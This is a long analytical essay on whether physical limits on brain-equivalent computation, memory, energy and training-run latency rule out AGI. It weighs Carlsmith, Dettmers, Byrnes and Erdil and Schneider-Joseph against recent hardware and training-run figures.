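The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second on average. Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 a second, but he cites a calculation that even an average of 1.8 a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain consumes. Multiplying the number of synapses by the signal rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second.

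The simplest way to compute one event is to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case the exact time course of the signal matters or he has overlooked something. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the synapses.

A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. This can add significantly to the computation, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, because a simulation normally updates every neuron at every time step but processes a synapse only when a signal arrives. The total then depends on how the neuron is modeled. The table gives Carlsmith's figures for a brain of 100 billion neurons.

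| Model of a neuron | Time step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| The simple unit used in artificial neural networks | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model: two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 1 millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model: electric currents through the cell's membrane | 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
| Neural network trained to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron | 1 millisecond | 10^21 |
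| The detailed simulation itself | not given | perhaps 10^24 |

Nearly all the disagreement about the brain's computing comes from the choice of model, which changes the estimate in this table by eleven orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about the number of synapses changes it by one. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model already includes more detail than a machine would need to perform the brain's tasks, and uses the range 10^13 to 10^17 for firing too.

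The network in the fourth row, which David Beniaguev and colleagues built in 2020, is the best evidence for a much higher figure. It used about ten million operations to predict one millisecond of one neuron's behaviour. But that neuron was itself a simulation, and a smaller network might have been enough. In a different test, on another type of cortical neuron, Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted more than 90 per cent of a detailed simulation's behaviour with one sum and one non-linear step.

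Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed with one another. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. His figures assume that the machine has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, an assumption Dettmers disputes.

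### Dettmers's figure of 10^21

Dettmers (2015) argued that older estimates treated neurons as far too simple. A neuron receives most of its signals on branching fibres called dendrites. Strong signals can set off a local discharge in one branch, called a dendritic spike, which amplifies signals in the branches around it. Dettmers compared this process to a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that recognises images by applying small filters across them, and argued that a single neuron does about as much computing as a whole network of that kind.

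His estimate multiplies the following numbers.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion |
| Rate per second | 200 |
| Synapses per neuron × time steps | 10,000 × 5 |
| Branches per dendrite × dendrites per neuron × time steps | 5 × 50 × 5 |

The product is 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The five time steps come from psychology. People take 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, or two to six frames of ordinary video. Dettmers called the result a lower bound because it omits learning, the proteins and genes that alter a neuron's behaviour, and the brain's non-neuronal cells. He concluded that a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely in this century.

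Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, replied in 2021 that the multiplication includes unnecessary work. It pairs each of a neuron's 10,000 synapses with each of its 250 branches, but most of the resulting 2.5 million pairs match a synapse with a branch it is not on. A simulation can process each synapse once, add up the effects on each branch, and then combine the branches. That takes about 10,250 steps, some 240 times fewer.

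Byrnes made a similar objection about time. Dettmers pairs five past moments at the synapses with five at the branches, which multiplies the work by 25. A simulation could keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it at each step, so this factor should be close to one. Most synapses have received no signal for hundreds of milliseconds, and skipping them reduces the work by roughly another factor of ten. Together, the changes reduce the estimate about 50,000-fold, to 2 × 10^16. Byrnes offered this as a case against 10^21 and asked readers not to treat it as his own estimate, but it falls within Carlsmith's range.

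Dettmers's estimate is also weak because it relies on the cerebellum. He wrote that this structure does almost all of the brain's computation, since it holds most of the neurons and includes cells with about 100,000 synapses each. By that measure, an elephant, with 251 billion neurons in its cerebellum, should do several times as much computing as a person. If 10^21 mostly measures the cerebellum, it is a poor measure of what makes people more intelligent than elephants.

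Thermodynamics also gives reason to doubt that the brain performs Dettmers's 10^21 operations per second. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. At Dettmers's rate, a brain running on 20 watts would have about 1.9 × 10^-20 joules for each operation, enough to erase six bits. That is very close to the physical limit, whereas Levy and Calvert found that a neuron uses about a hundred million times the minimum energy per bit. The figure makes more sense as the number of operations needed to simulate one particular model of the brain, which can be far larger than the number the brain carries out.

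### Imitating a neuron and doing its work

Byrnes's broader objection applies to any estimate based on biological detail. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he compares two ways a laptop can multiply numbers. The processor can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. The answer is the same, but the simulation takes many orders of magnitude more work.

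His other example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfect reproduction of the console struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, whose processor was a thousand times as fast. Programs that merely played the games well had run on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

The comparison also works in reverse. A person simulating a computer with pencil and paper might manage one operation every few seconds. This is because brains are bad at imitating chips, just as chips are bad at imitating brains, and it doesn't make the brain weaker than a pocket calculator.

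Dettmers anticipated this kind of reply in 2015 and called it arrogant. He argued that nobody understands how the brain learns, so nobody can promise a way to do it with less computation. He added that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make brains efficient, because animals that wasted energy risked starving. He accepted that an aeroplane can fly without copying every detail of a bird, but asked how to tell which details matter. He also objected that the claim to have better algorithms than the brain's is unfalsifiable, since people can prove it only by building them.

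He is right that nobody has shown how much of the brain's detail a machine can leave out. But that uncertainty hurts his own case more, because he needs to show that a conventional machine cannot match the brain's computing. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, but not that a new bridge needs that many. Similarly, a sound estimate of the brain's computing shows how much is enough, but an argument for impossibility needs the minimum, which none of these methods provides.

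Evolution also made the brain efficient only for its own materials and for the tasks our ancestors faced. Byrnes suspects that the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow nerve signals, and a chip would not need such a workaround. Chess is a clearer example. Evolution never selected people for it, so their brains are a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Moravec took the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over world champion Garry Kasparov as support for his yardstick. But Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who observed in 2018 that playing chess far better than any person takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

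Byrnes estimates that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough. He thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that a gaming computer from 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed, after researchers had invented the algorithm and spent a few years improving it. These estimates are much less secure than his criticism of Dettmers. He allows a factor of about 100 for the difference between simulating neurons and running their algorithm directly, but admits that he does not justify it. His estimates also can't be checked, because no one has the algorithm he has in mind.

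### Memory for 100 trillion synapses

A machine that can do enough arithmetic to match the brain could still have too little memory. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths in one of his brain simulations, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step.

The earlier calculation assumed that the brain has 10^14 synapses and that each takes one byte to store, for a total of 100 terabytes. Reading every synapse once a second takes a bandwidth of 100 terabytes per second. Nvidia packs 72 Blackwell-generation chips into one rack. With the B200's memory, a rack holds about 13 terabytes and can read 576 terabytes per second. That is nearly six times the required bandwidth but only about an eighth of the required memory, so storing data for all the synapses would take eight racks.

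The next table varies the assumptions. Reading each synapse 200 times a second matches Dettmers's rate. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a signal had arrived, would read each one 1,000 times a second.

| Synapses | Bytes per synapse | Reads per second | Memory needed (TB) | Bandwidth needed (TB/s) | Racks to hold it | Racks to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
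| 10^14 | 1/8 | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^14 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 10^14 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 1 |
| 10^14 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 8 | 35 |
| 10^14 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 8 | 174 |
| 10^15 | 4 | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 309 | 7 |
| 10^15 | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000,000 | 309 | about 6,900 |

At realistic firing rates, memory capacity determines how large the machine must be, and bandwidth is plentiful. Bandwidth becomes the limit when each synapse is read more than about 45 times a second, regardless of how many bytes it needs. Only the last row requires more chips than the roughly 100,000 on which OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. That row assumes the highest synapse count, four bytes per synapse, and a program that wastes nearly all its reads.

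One byte per synapse is probably more than is needed to store the strength alone. Carlsmith cites estimates from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, and guesses that eight would be adequate. Synapses also have slower chemical states that affect learning, and a simulation that tracked them would need more memory. Byrnes argues that the brain has learned at most about 100 billion bits of information that could not be compressed, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit into 7 per cent of one B200's memory. If he is right, most of the 100 terabytes is redundant, though a machine would need a way to compress it.

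When a neuron fires, it sends its signal to all of its thousand or more outgoing synapses. A program can store these next to each other and read them as one block. Reading them one at a time would waste bandwidth, because HBM delivers at least 32 bytes per read.

The signals must also travel between chips. A label identifying which of 86 billion neurons fired takes five bytes. If every neuron fired once a second and its label went to every chip, each chip would receive 430 gigabytes per second. The 900-gigabyte-per-second links that Zhao and colleagues considered for DeepSeek-V3 could carry this, but it is almost nine times the capacity of their 50-gigabyte-per-second links. Keeping neighbouring neurons on the same chip would reduce this traffic.

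Arithmetic is the least of the eight-rack machine's problems. Its 576 chips can together perform up to 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, about 26 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Reaching Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s would take about 240,000 B200s at their peak rate, or over a million at the 20 per cent utilisation that Fu reports for training runs. The larger number is only about ten times as many chips as a single company has already used to train one model.

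### A kilowatt for fetching, and the limits of density

Dettmers's case looks stronger for energy. In an online debate, Jake Cannell, who has written about the physical efficiency of the brain, estimated the energy a computer needs to move data. Moving one bit along a wire takes about 10^-19 joules per nanometre. Bringing an 8-bit value one centimetre from off-chip memory therefore takes close to 10^-11 joules, and doing this 10^14 times a second takes about a kilowatt. By Cannell's estimate, moving the data alone takes a hundred times the power the brain uses. The brain avoids moving this data because its synapses store their strengths where they use them.

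Cannell's figure is a minimum for the wire alone, while Dally's estimate for a complete access to main memory gives about 16 kilowatts for the same job. Even that much electricity costs little more than a dollar an hour at seven cents per kilowatt-hour, a commercial rate in the United States. Batching can also spread the energy of each fetch over several inputs.

In a forum comment written about five years after his brain essay, Dettmers argued that silicon can never reach the brain's density of computation. In his view, a chip packed that tightly would overheat. Even if engineers could cool it, he said, they could not manufacture it, because stacking a few extra layers of memory already ruins so many chips that it is barely profitable. He expected little improvement because manufacturing tools were close to their physical limits. He concluded that AGI, by which he meant a system that makes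 no silly mistakes a competent person would avoid, would be "physically impossible with classical computers".

Ma and Patterson's figures show that stacked memory has done better than he expected, with one HBM stack now holding up to 16 times as much as in 2013. He may still be right that no chip will ever match the brain within 20 watts and 1.5 litres. But a machine doesn't have to be that small or use that little power to do the same computing. A data centre can spread the work over several racks and cool each one separately.

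Dettmers also replied to this, writing that the speed of light is fixed and that "networking scales abysmally", so a cluster eventually becomes too large to gain anything from more chips. But signal delay is not a serious obstacle to running one brain-sized model at human speed. A signal covers 100 metres in 600 nanoseconds, by Dally's figure for wires outside a chip. A nerve signal takes 25 milliseconds to cross between the brain's hemispheres, about 40,000 times as long.

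### The price of an hour's thought

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue that a machine that can exist may still cost too much to use. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who had studied possible successors to the transistor, worked at OpenAI. They agree that AGI is possible, and even likely in the long run, but doubt that by 2043 it will do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less.

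They put the brain's computing at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They started from estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 and multiplied by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones, and by about 100 because neurons compute all the time, not only when they fire. An Nvidia H100 did perhaps 10^15 useful operations per second, and they assumed an optimistic rental price of $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain would then take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. At the upper end, electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour. Costs would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

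They thought chips could supply one or two of those orders of magnitude. At the recent pace, computation per dollar would improve about 38-fold in 15 years, and they expected the pace to slow. The rest would have to come from AGI needing less computation than a brain. They spread their guesses about how much it would need evenly, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation to more than 100,000 times as much as a brain's, and arrived at a 16 per cent chance that costs would fall far enough. Multiplying this by nine other probabilities, for robots, chip production, regulation, war and so on, gave 0.4 per cent. If costs were certain to fall far enough, the product would still be only 2.5 per cent, so most of their pessimism comes from the other nine probabilities.

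Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make two corrections to the estimate of the brain's computing, and both are open to question. The first is for neurons that compute at every time step, but Carlsmith had already allowed for this and still arrived at no more than 10^17 FLOP/s. The second, a factor of 1,000, depends on Beniaguev's network, which they describe as predicting laboratory data, although it imitated a simulation.

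With a lower figure, memory becomes the main expense. The 576 chips in the eight-rack example would cost $1,440 an hour at $2.50 each, and B200s probably rent for more. But those racks can read every synapse about 46 times a second, so they could run 46 copies of the same brain at one read a second each, for about $31 an hour per copy. The copies would have to share one set of synapses, and a copy that learned by changing its own would need memory for the changes.

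Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's assumption about how much computation useful work requires looks too high so far. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and performs two operations with each. At 20 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone types, that is 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A model that used a trillion weights per token and wrote 100 tokens a second would need 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 500,000 times less than their figure for the brain. They gave only a 10 per cent chance that AGI would need 10^16 FLOP/s or less. At their 2023 prices, the larger model would cost about 50 cents an hour to run, or $2.50 if it used the chips a fifth as efficiently as they assumed.

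These figures are conclusive only for work that language models can do. Huang would count such models as AGI, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition requires AGI to do nearly every job, and a model that could do so might need far more computation. Their hardware assumption has held up better. A B200 has 2.3 times the peak 8-bit rate of an H100, and they had measured a 2.1-fold gain in computation per dollar from the previous generation to the H100.

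## How distance limits the size of a training run

Running a finished model is easier to spread over many chips than training one. Two users' conversations don't depend on each other, so a company can serve them on machines that never exchange data. During training, all the chips work on the same weights, and each needs the others' results before it can continue.

Each training step uses one batch of text. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order, and the model predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the system goes through the layers in reverse and calculates the gradient, a list of the changes to the weights that would reduce the errors. It then adjusts the weights. Extra chips can share the work within a layer or a batch, but each layer has to wait for the previous layer to finish, and each batch has to wait for the weights to be updated after the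 previous batch.

A single chip would be far too slow for a large training run. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives the example of a GPU that processes 10,000 tokens a second, which would take more than three years to process a trillion tokens. The chip would also run out of memory, because training often needs 4 to 10 times as much memory as the model itself.

### Four ways to divide the work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) that there are only four basic ways to divide this work among chips. Large training runs combine them.

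| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What they exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the whole model and a share of the batch | Gradients | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A block of each layer's weights | Partial sums | Several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output of the last layer they hold | Whenever a token moves on to the next group |
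| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | The intermediate results for each token | After nearly every layer |

In data parallelism, the copies of the model have to add up their gradients so that they all change their weights in the same way. This operation is called an all-reduce. If N chips each hold one number, collecting the total takes at least N − 1 messages, and sending it to the other chips takes another N − 1. Each copy therefore receives about two numbers per weight in every step, however many copies there are.

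Tensor parallelism requires more frequent exchanges, because no chip has a layer's full result until the chips combine their partial sums. But engineers can cut a table of weights both lengthwise and crosswise, so splitting it into four times as many blocks only about doubles the total traffic.

Pipeline parallelism moves little data but can leave chips idle. If eight groups of chips hold successive layers, the last group sits idle until the other seven have processed the batch. Engineers therefore split the batch into microbatches, so that later groups can start before the first group has finished the whole batch. With p groups and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). Eight groups are idle 47 per cent of the time with eight microbatches, but only 11 per cent with 56. A newer schedule fills the idle time by postponing part of the backward pass, but it needs about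 twice as many microbatches as groups and about twice the memory.

Combining the methods reduces the traffic. In a simplified calculation for a model without experts, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that the best way to use 16 times as many chips is to have twice as many copies of the model, twice as many groups of layers and four times as many tensor blocks.

### Small messages and long waits

Every exchange has a fixed delay, plus a time that depends on the amount of data. For an all-reduce among N chips connected in a ring, Reddi gives the formula

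time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × M/B + 2 × (N − 1) × a

where M is the amount of data, B the bandwidth of each link and a the fixed delay per message. Suppose 1,000 chips have links of 50 gigabytes per second and a delay of one microsecond. Adding up one gigabyte takes 40 milliseconds for the data and 2 for the delays. Adding up one megabyte takes only 0.04 milliseconds for the data but still 2 for the delays, so faster links would hardly help.

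Communication delays between chips slowed the training of Apertus, a language model, on the Swiss supercomputer Alps. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the chips exchanged many small messages, and the fixed delay for each one added up even where bandwidth was sufficient. Merging the messages into fewer, larger ones helped. After this and other changes, training for the version with 70 billion weights achieved about 80 per cent of the ideal speed-up on 4,096 GPUs.

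Congestion also slows larger networks. *X-MoE* (2025) timed the exchanges between experts on the Frontier supercomputer and found that they took about as long on 256 GPUs as on 32, but much longer on more than 256. A rack at Frontier holds up to 256 GPUs, so the likely cause is traffic between racks, where other users' jobs compete for the same links. On 512 and 1,024 GPUs, some exchanges took more than half a second. A signal could travel around the Earth in that time, so distance accounts for almost none of the delay.

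### Where utilisation begins to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wanted to know how large a training run could become before communication slowed it down. Testing this directly would take millions of GPUs, so they built a mathematical model. It represents a neural network as a stack of blocks, each with two tables of weights and optionally divided into experts. They left out the comparisons between tokens in attention and several smaller operations, because multiplying by the weights makes up most of the arithmetic. A simulator then searches for the combination of the four methods that lets the smallest cluster finish a run of a given size in three months.

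The more chips share a calculation, the more data each has to move per operation. A matrix multiplication has three dimensions, so one chip's share can be pictured as a cube whose volume represents the arithmetic it does and whose surface represents the data it exchanges with other chips. With eight times as many chips, each cube is half as wide, so each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but still exchanges a quarter of the data, or twice as much per operation. Once bandwidth limits the speed, eight times as many chips finish the job only about four times as fast.

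In the simulator, this decline starts at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a dense model trained on H100s. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the start as the point where utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. A run of that size would take about 2.6 million H100s three months at their full 16-bit rate.

Newer chips don't always raise this limit. It rose from 3 × 10^27 FLOP for the V100, an older Nvidia GPU, to 3 × 10^28 for its successor, the A100, then fell slightly for the H100. From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic became about three times as fast, but the links between servers became only twice as fast. Dettmers's premise that arithmetic outpaces data movement therefore holds between chips as well as within them.

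### The latency wall

Adding chips can make up for low bandwidth, though wastefully, because each new chip brings its own links. It can't make up for latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the size beyond which delays alone make a run take longer than three months, even with unlimited chips. The limit depends on four quantities:

- b, the number of tokens in a batch
- L, the number of blocks in the model
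- t, the shortest possible time for one matrix multiplication and the exchange that goes with it
- T, the time allowed for training.

Each block contains two multiplications that have to follow one another, and both the forward and the backward pass go through every block. A step therefore takes at least 4 × L × t. The model also needs about 20 tokens of text per weight, according to a widely used rule for getting the best result from a given amount of computation. A model with N weights therefore needs 20N/b steps, so the run takes at least 80 × N × L × t/b. Setting this equal to T gives the largest possible model:

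N = b × T/(80 × L × t)

Training takes about six operations per weight and token, or 120 × N² in total. The latency wall is therefore

largest run in FLOP = (3/160) × (b × T/(L × t))²

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and a delay of 9 microseconds. Each block then takes at least 36 microseconds per step, so each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A 90-day run therefore fits at most 2.16 billion steps, which process 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, the model has about 430 trillion weights, and training it takes 2 × 10^31 FLOP. A larger model would need more tokens, and so more steps than fit into 90 days.

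These delays hardly matter in present training runs, where a single multiplication on one GPU typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. They would matter near the wall because developers would have to split each multiplication across so many chips that the arithmetic would take almost no time.

Distance accounts for only part of the 9 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even the smallest multiplication on an A100 takes about 4.5 microseconds, mostly because a GPU takes time to start and finish a program. By Dally's figure for wires outside a chip, a signal could travel 1.5 kilometres in 9 microseconds. The chips that share a layer could be much closer together than that. The copies of the model can be farther apart because they exchange gradients only once per step.

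Dettmers is therefore right that, for a run with a deadline, a cluster eventually becomes too large to gain anything from more chips. The formula estimates this limit, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that the estimate could be off by one or two orders of magnitude, because an error in any of the four quantities is squared.

Several of their assumptions are optimistic. They assume that an all-reduce takes no longer with more participants, although in a ring it does, and that chips never fail. If each of 100,000 machines failed once in ten years, one would fail about every 53 minutes. Developers also often train smaller models on more than 20 tokens per weight, because smaller models are cheaper to use. Since the delays limit the number of tokens rather than the number of weights, the wall would be a tenth as high at 200 tokens per weight.

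### What would move the limits

Because the formula contains squares, modest improvements also raise the wall substantially. Doubling the batch or halving the number of blocks quadruples it, and allowing nine months for the run instead of three would raise it ninefold. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer does better to wait for newer hardware and methods.

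The table shows Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's results for larger changes. The two entries of 2 × 10^33 follow from the formula. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between neighbouring GPUs, links only eight at a time in the baseline.

| Change | Utilisation begins to fall (FLOP) | Latency wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None (H100 servers of 2024) | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^31 |
| All delays a tenth as long | 1 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^33 |
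| NVLink speeds between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^31 |
| Both of these | 5 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Batches that grow much faster with the size of the run | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^36 |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology like today's could cut delays by about tenfold at most. The exchange would then take only a few times as long as reading a chip's own main memory.

The size of the batch matters more. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but at some point the gradient is accurate enough and more text in the same step adds little. A formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 describes this:

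progress per step = greatest possible progress/(1 + c/b)

Here c is the critical batch size. A batch of size c achieves half the greatest possible progress. A batch ten times as large achieves 91 per cent, so it uses ten times the text for less than twice the progress.

The critical batch size rises as models improve, because smaller errors are harder to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive that it grows with roughly the sixth root of the training computation, while DeepSeek's researchers reported something close to the cube root. If the computation grows a millionfold, the first rule allows batches 10 times as large and the second about 100 times. The last row of the table uses the second rule. A run of 3 × 10^36 FLOP would take more energy than the world uses in a year, so energy would limit training before latency did. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the second rule rather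 optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models were small for the amount of text they learned from.

Making models wider and shallower would help in the same way, because chips can share the work that extra width adds, while extra layers add waiting time. In the models that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph examined, the number of layers grew roughly as the number of weights to the power of 0.27, so a model ten times as large had nearly twice as many layers. They found little research on how much performance a model loses when it is wider and shallower than usual. In their baseline, batch size and the number of layers grow at about the same rate, so the benefit of larger batches is cancelled out by the waiting time from extra layers.

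### Where the largest runs stand

The largest training run of 2025 with a public estimate was that of xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but notes that the estimate rests on vague company statements. For GPT-6 Astra in 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size is about a twentieth of the size at which utilisation should begin to fall, and a twenty-thousandth of the latency wall.

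Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If growth continues at this rate from GPT-6 Astra, training runs will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2028 and the wall in late 2032. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected both to happen about a year sooner.

The largest training runs grew more slowly in 2025, but not because of latency. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI shifted its effort to post-training, the further training of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies used much of their computing power for experiments to find the best methods before committing to a long run.

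The hardware for much larger runs already exists. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the 8-bit rate that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses for an H100, the site could perform 2.3 × 10^28 operations in three months at full utilisation, or about 5 × 10^27 at 20 per cent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three companies as users, so no single run has had all of this capacity.

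Reaching the latency wall in three months would take about 1.5 billion H100s, even at full utilisation. At the power per chip of Colossus 2, these chips would draw 1.2 trillion watts, around a third of the world's average electricity consumption. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even a run of 10^30 FLOP, a twentieth of the wall, would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. A run at the wall would also need 8.6 × 10^15 tokens of text, nearly 600 times what DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, and that much text doesn't exist. Developers are therefore likely to be limited by money, power and data before they are limited by latency.

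### Several sites and reinforcement learning

*Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still cites both of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits without revising them. But developers now train models in ways that the two limits don't fully cover.

A training run can be spread over several sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) models links between sites with delays of up to 10 milliseconds. If the sites combined their changes every 100 steps, a 10-millisecond delay would add an average of only 0.1 milliseconds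 per step.

DiLoCo makes it easier to gather enough chips and electricity, but it doesn't by itself raise the latency wall. That limit comes from the layers within each copy of the model, which must still run one after another. DiLoCo would raise the wall only if it let developers use more text per step without wasting it.

*Agora* (2026) trains a model on computers connected over the internet, with different computers holding different layers. Latency and the type of GPU limited training speed, while bandwidth above a minimum made no difference. Its analysis suggests that latency becomes easier to hide as models get wider, because each computer has more arithmetic to do while the round-trip time stays the same. This is compatible with the latency wall, because a developer with a deadline has to divide the extra work among more machines until they again spend most of their time waiting.

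Reinforcement learning, a growing part of post-training, needs less communication between machines. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the system changes the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The attempts don't depend on one another, so thousands of machines in different places can work on them at once. These machines only need to send back the text of each attempt and its score, and occasionally receive new weights.

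Within each attempt, however, the model writes one token at a time. With Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's delays and 100 blocks, a forward pass takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, so an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes at least three minutes. If each round had to wait for the one before, three months would allow about 43,000 rounds, compared with 2.16 billion steps in the earlier example. Developers can overlap rounds by letting some attempts use slightly outdated weights. They can also include as many attempts as they like in each round, but extra attempts at the same tasks bring diminishing returns, just as larger batches do. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph didn't model reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from their wall how large this kind of training can become.

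### How much training AGI needs

The latency wall rules out AGI only if AGI needs more training than the wall allows. As one comparison, a human brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s does 10^24 FLOP in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. The table repeats this calculation for the previous section's estimates of the brain's computing speed.

| Estimate of the brain's computing | Total over a billion seconds | Lifetimes in GPT-6 Astra's training | Lifetimes below the latency wall |
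|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 10^22 FLOP | 100,000 | 2 billion |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 20 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (high end of his range) | 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 200,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s (Dettmers, 2015) | 10^30 FLOP | 0.001 | 20 |

Even using Dettmers's own figure for the brain, a lifetime's computation is only a twentieth of the limit that distance sets on a training run. But a run that large would be 50 times the size at which utilisation begins to fall on H100s, so it would be inefficient as well as expensive.

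However, the computation in a human lifetime is a poor guide to how much a machine needs. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a neural network usually starts with random weights. Present models also learn less from each example. DeepSeek-V3 learned from at least ten thousand times as much text as a person hears and reads while growing up. By Carlsmith's central figure, GPT-6 Astra's training took about 1,000 lifetimes of computation, and it still can't do everything people can, so one lifetime's worth is not enough with present methods. Better methods could need less than a lifetime's worth, since much of the brain's activity is for controlling the body, not for learning.

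The other common comparison is with all the computation done by nervous systems during the evolution that produced the brain. Nervous systems have existed for about a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds. If all the nervous systems alive at any one time together do the equivalent of about 10^25 FLOP/s, the total is around 3 × 10^41 FLOP. Ajeya Cotra used a similar figure, about 10^41 FLOP, in a 2020 report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. Her figure is 5 billion times the latency wall and about 30,000 times the most optimistic version of it. If AGI needed this much training, no conventional machine could provide it in three months.

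There is little reason to think that it does. Nearly all of that computation went into small animals finding food and avoiding predators, and evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than intelligence. Each life also contributed very little information, because an animal's experience affected the next generation only through how many offspring it had. Training adjusts every weight after every batch, and researchers can start from designs that already work. Even so, the evolutionary figure isn't a safe upper limit, because intelligence may have been a lucky outcome that evolution would rarely repeat. People would find themselves on a planet where it had evolved whether that was likely or not.

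The three-month limit is also a commercial choice. Developers can continue training an existing model instead of starting again, and nothing in physics prevents a run from lasting 18 years, as long as a human childhood. In that time, the same chips with the same delays could complete about 73 times as many steps, which would raise the latency wall to around 10^35 FLOP.

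## Whether gains from chips and scale have run out

Physical limits allow training runs far larger than any so far, so the case against AGI has to rest on economic premises. These are that GPUs no longer improve, that each equal step of progress needs a multiple of the resources of the last, and that, as of December 2025, scaling had one or two years left. Figures up to late 2026 provide a first test of these premises.

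### Performance per dollar since 2018

The prices of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs don't support Dettmers's claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018. He knows these chips well, and recalls in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that Nvidia built findings from his research on short number formats into them.

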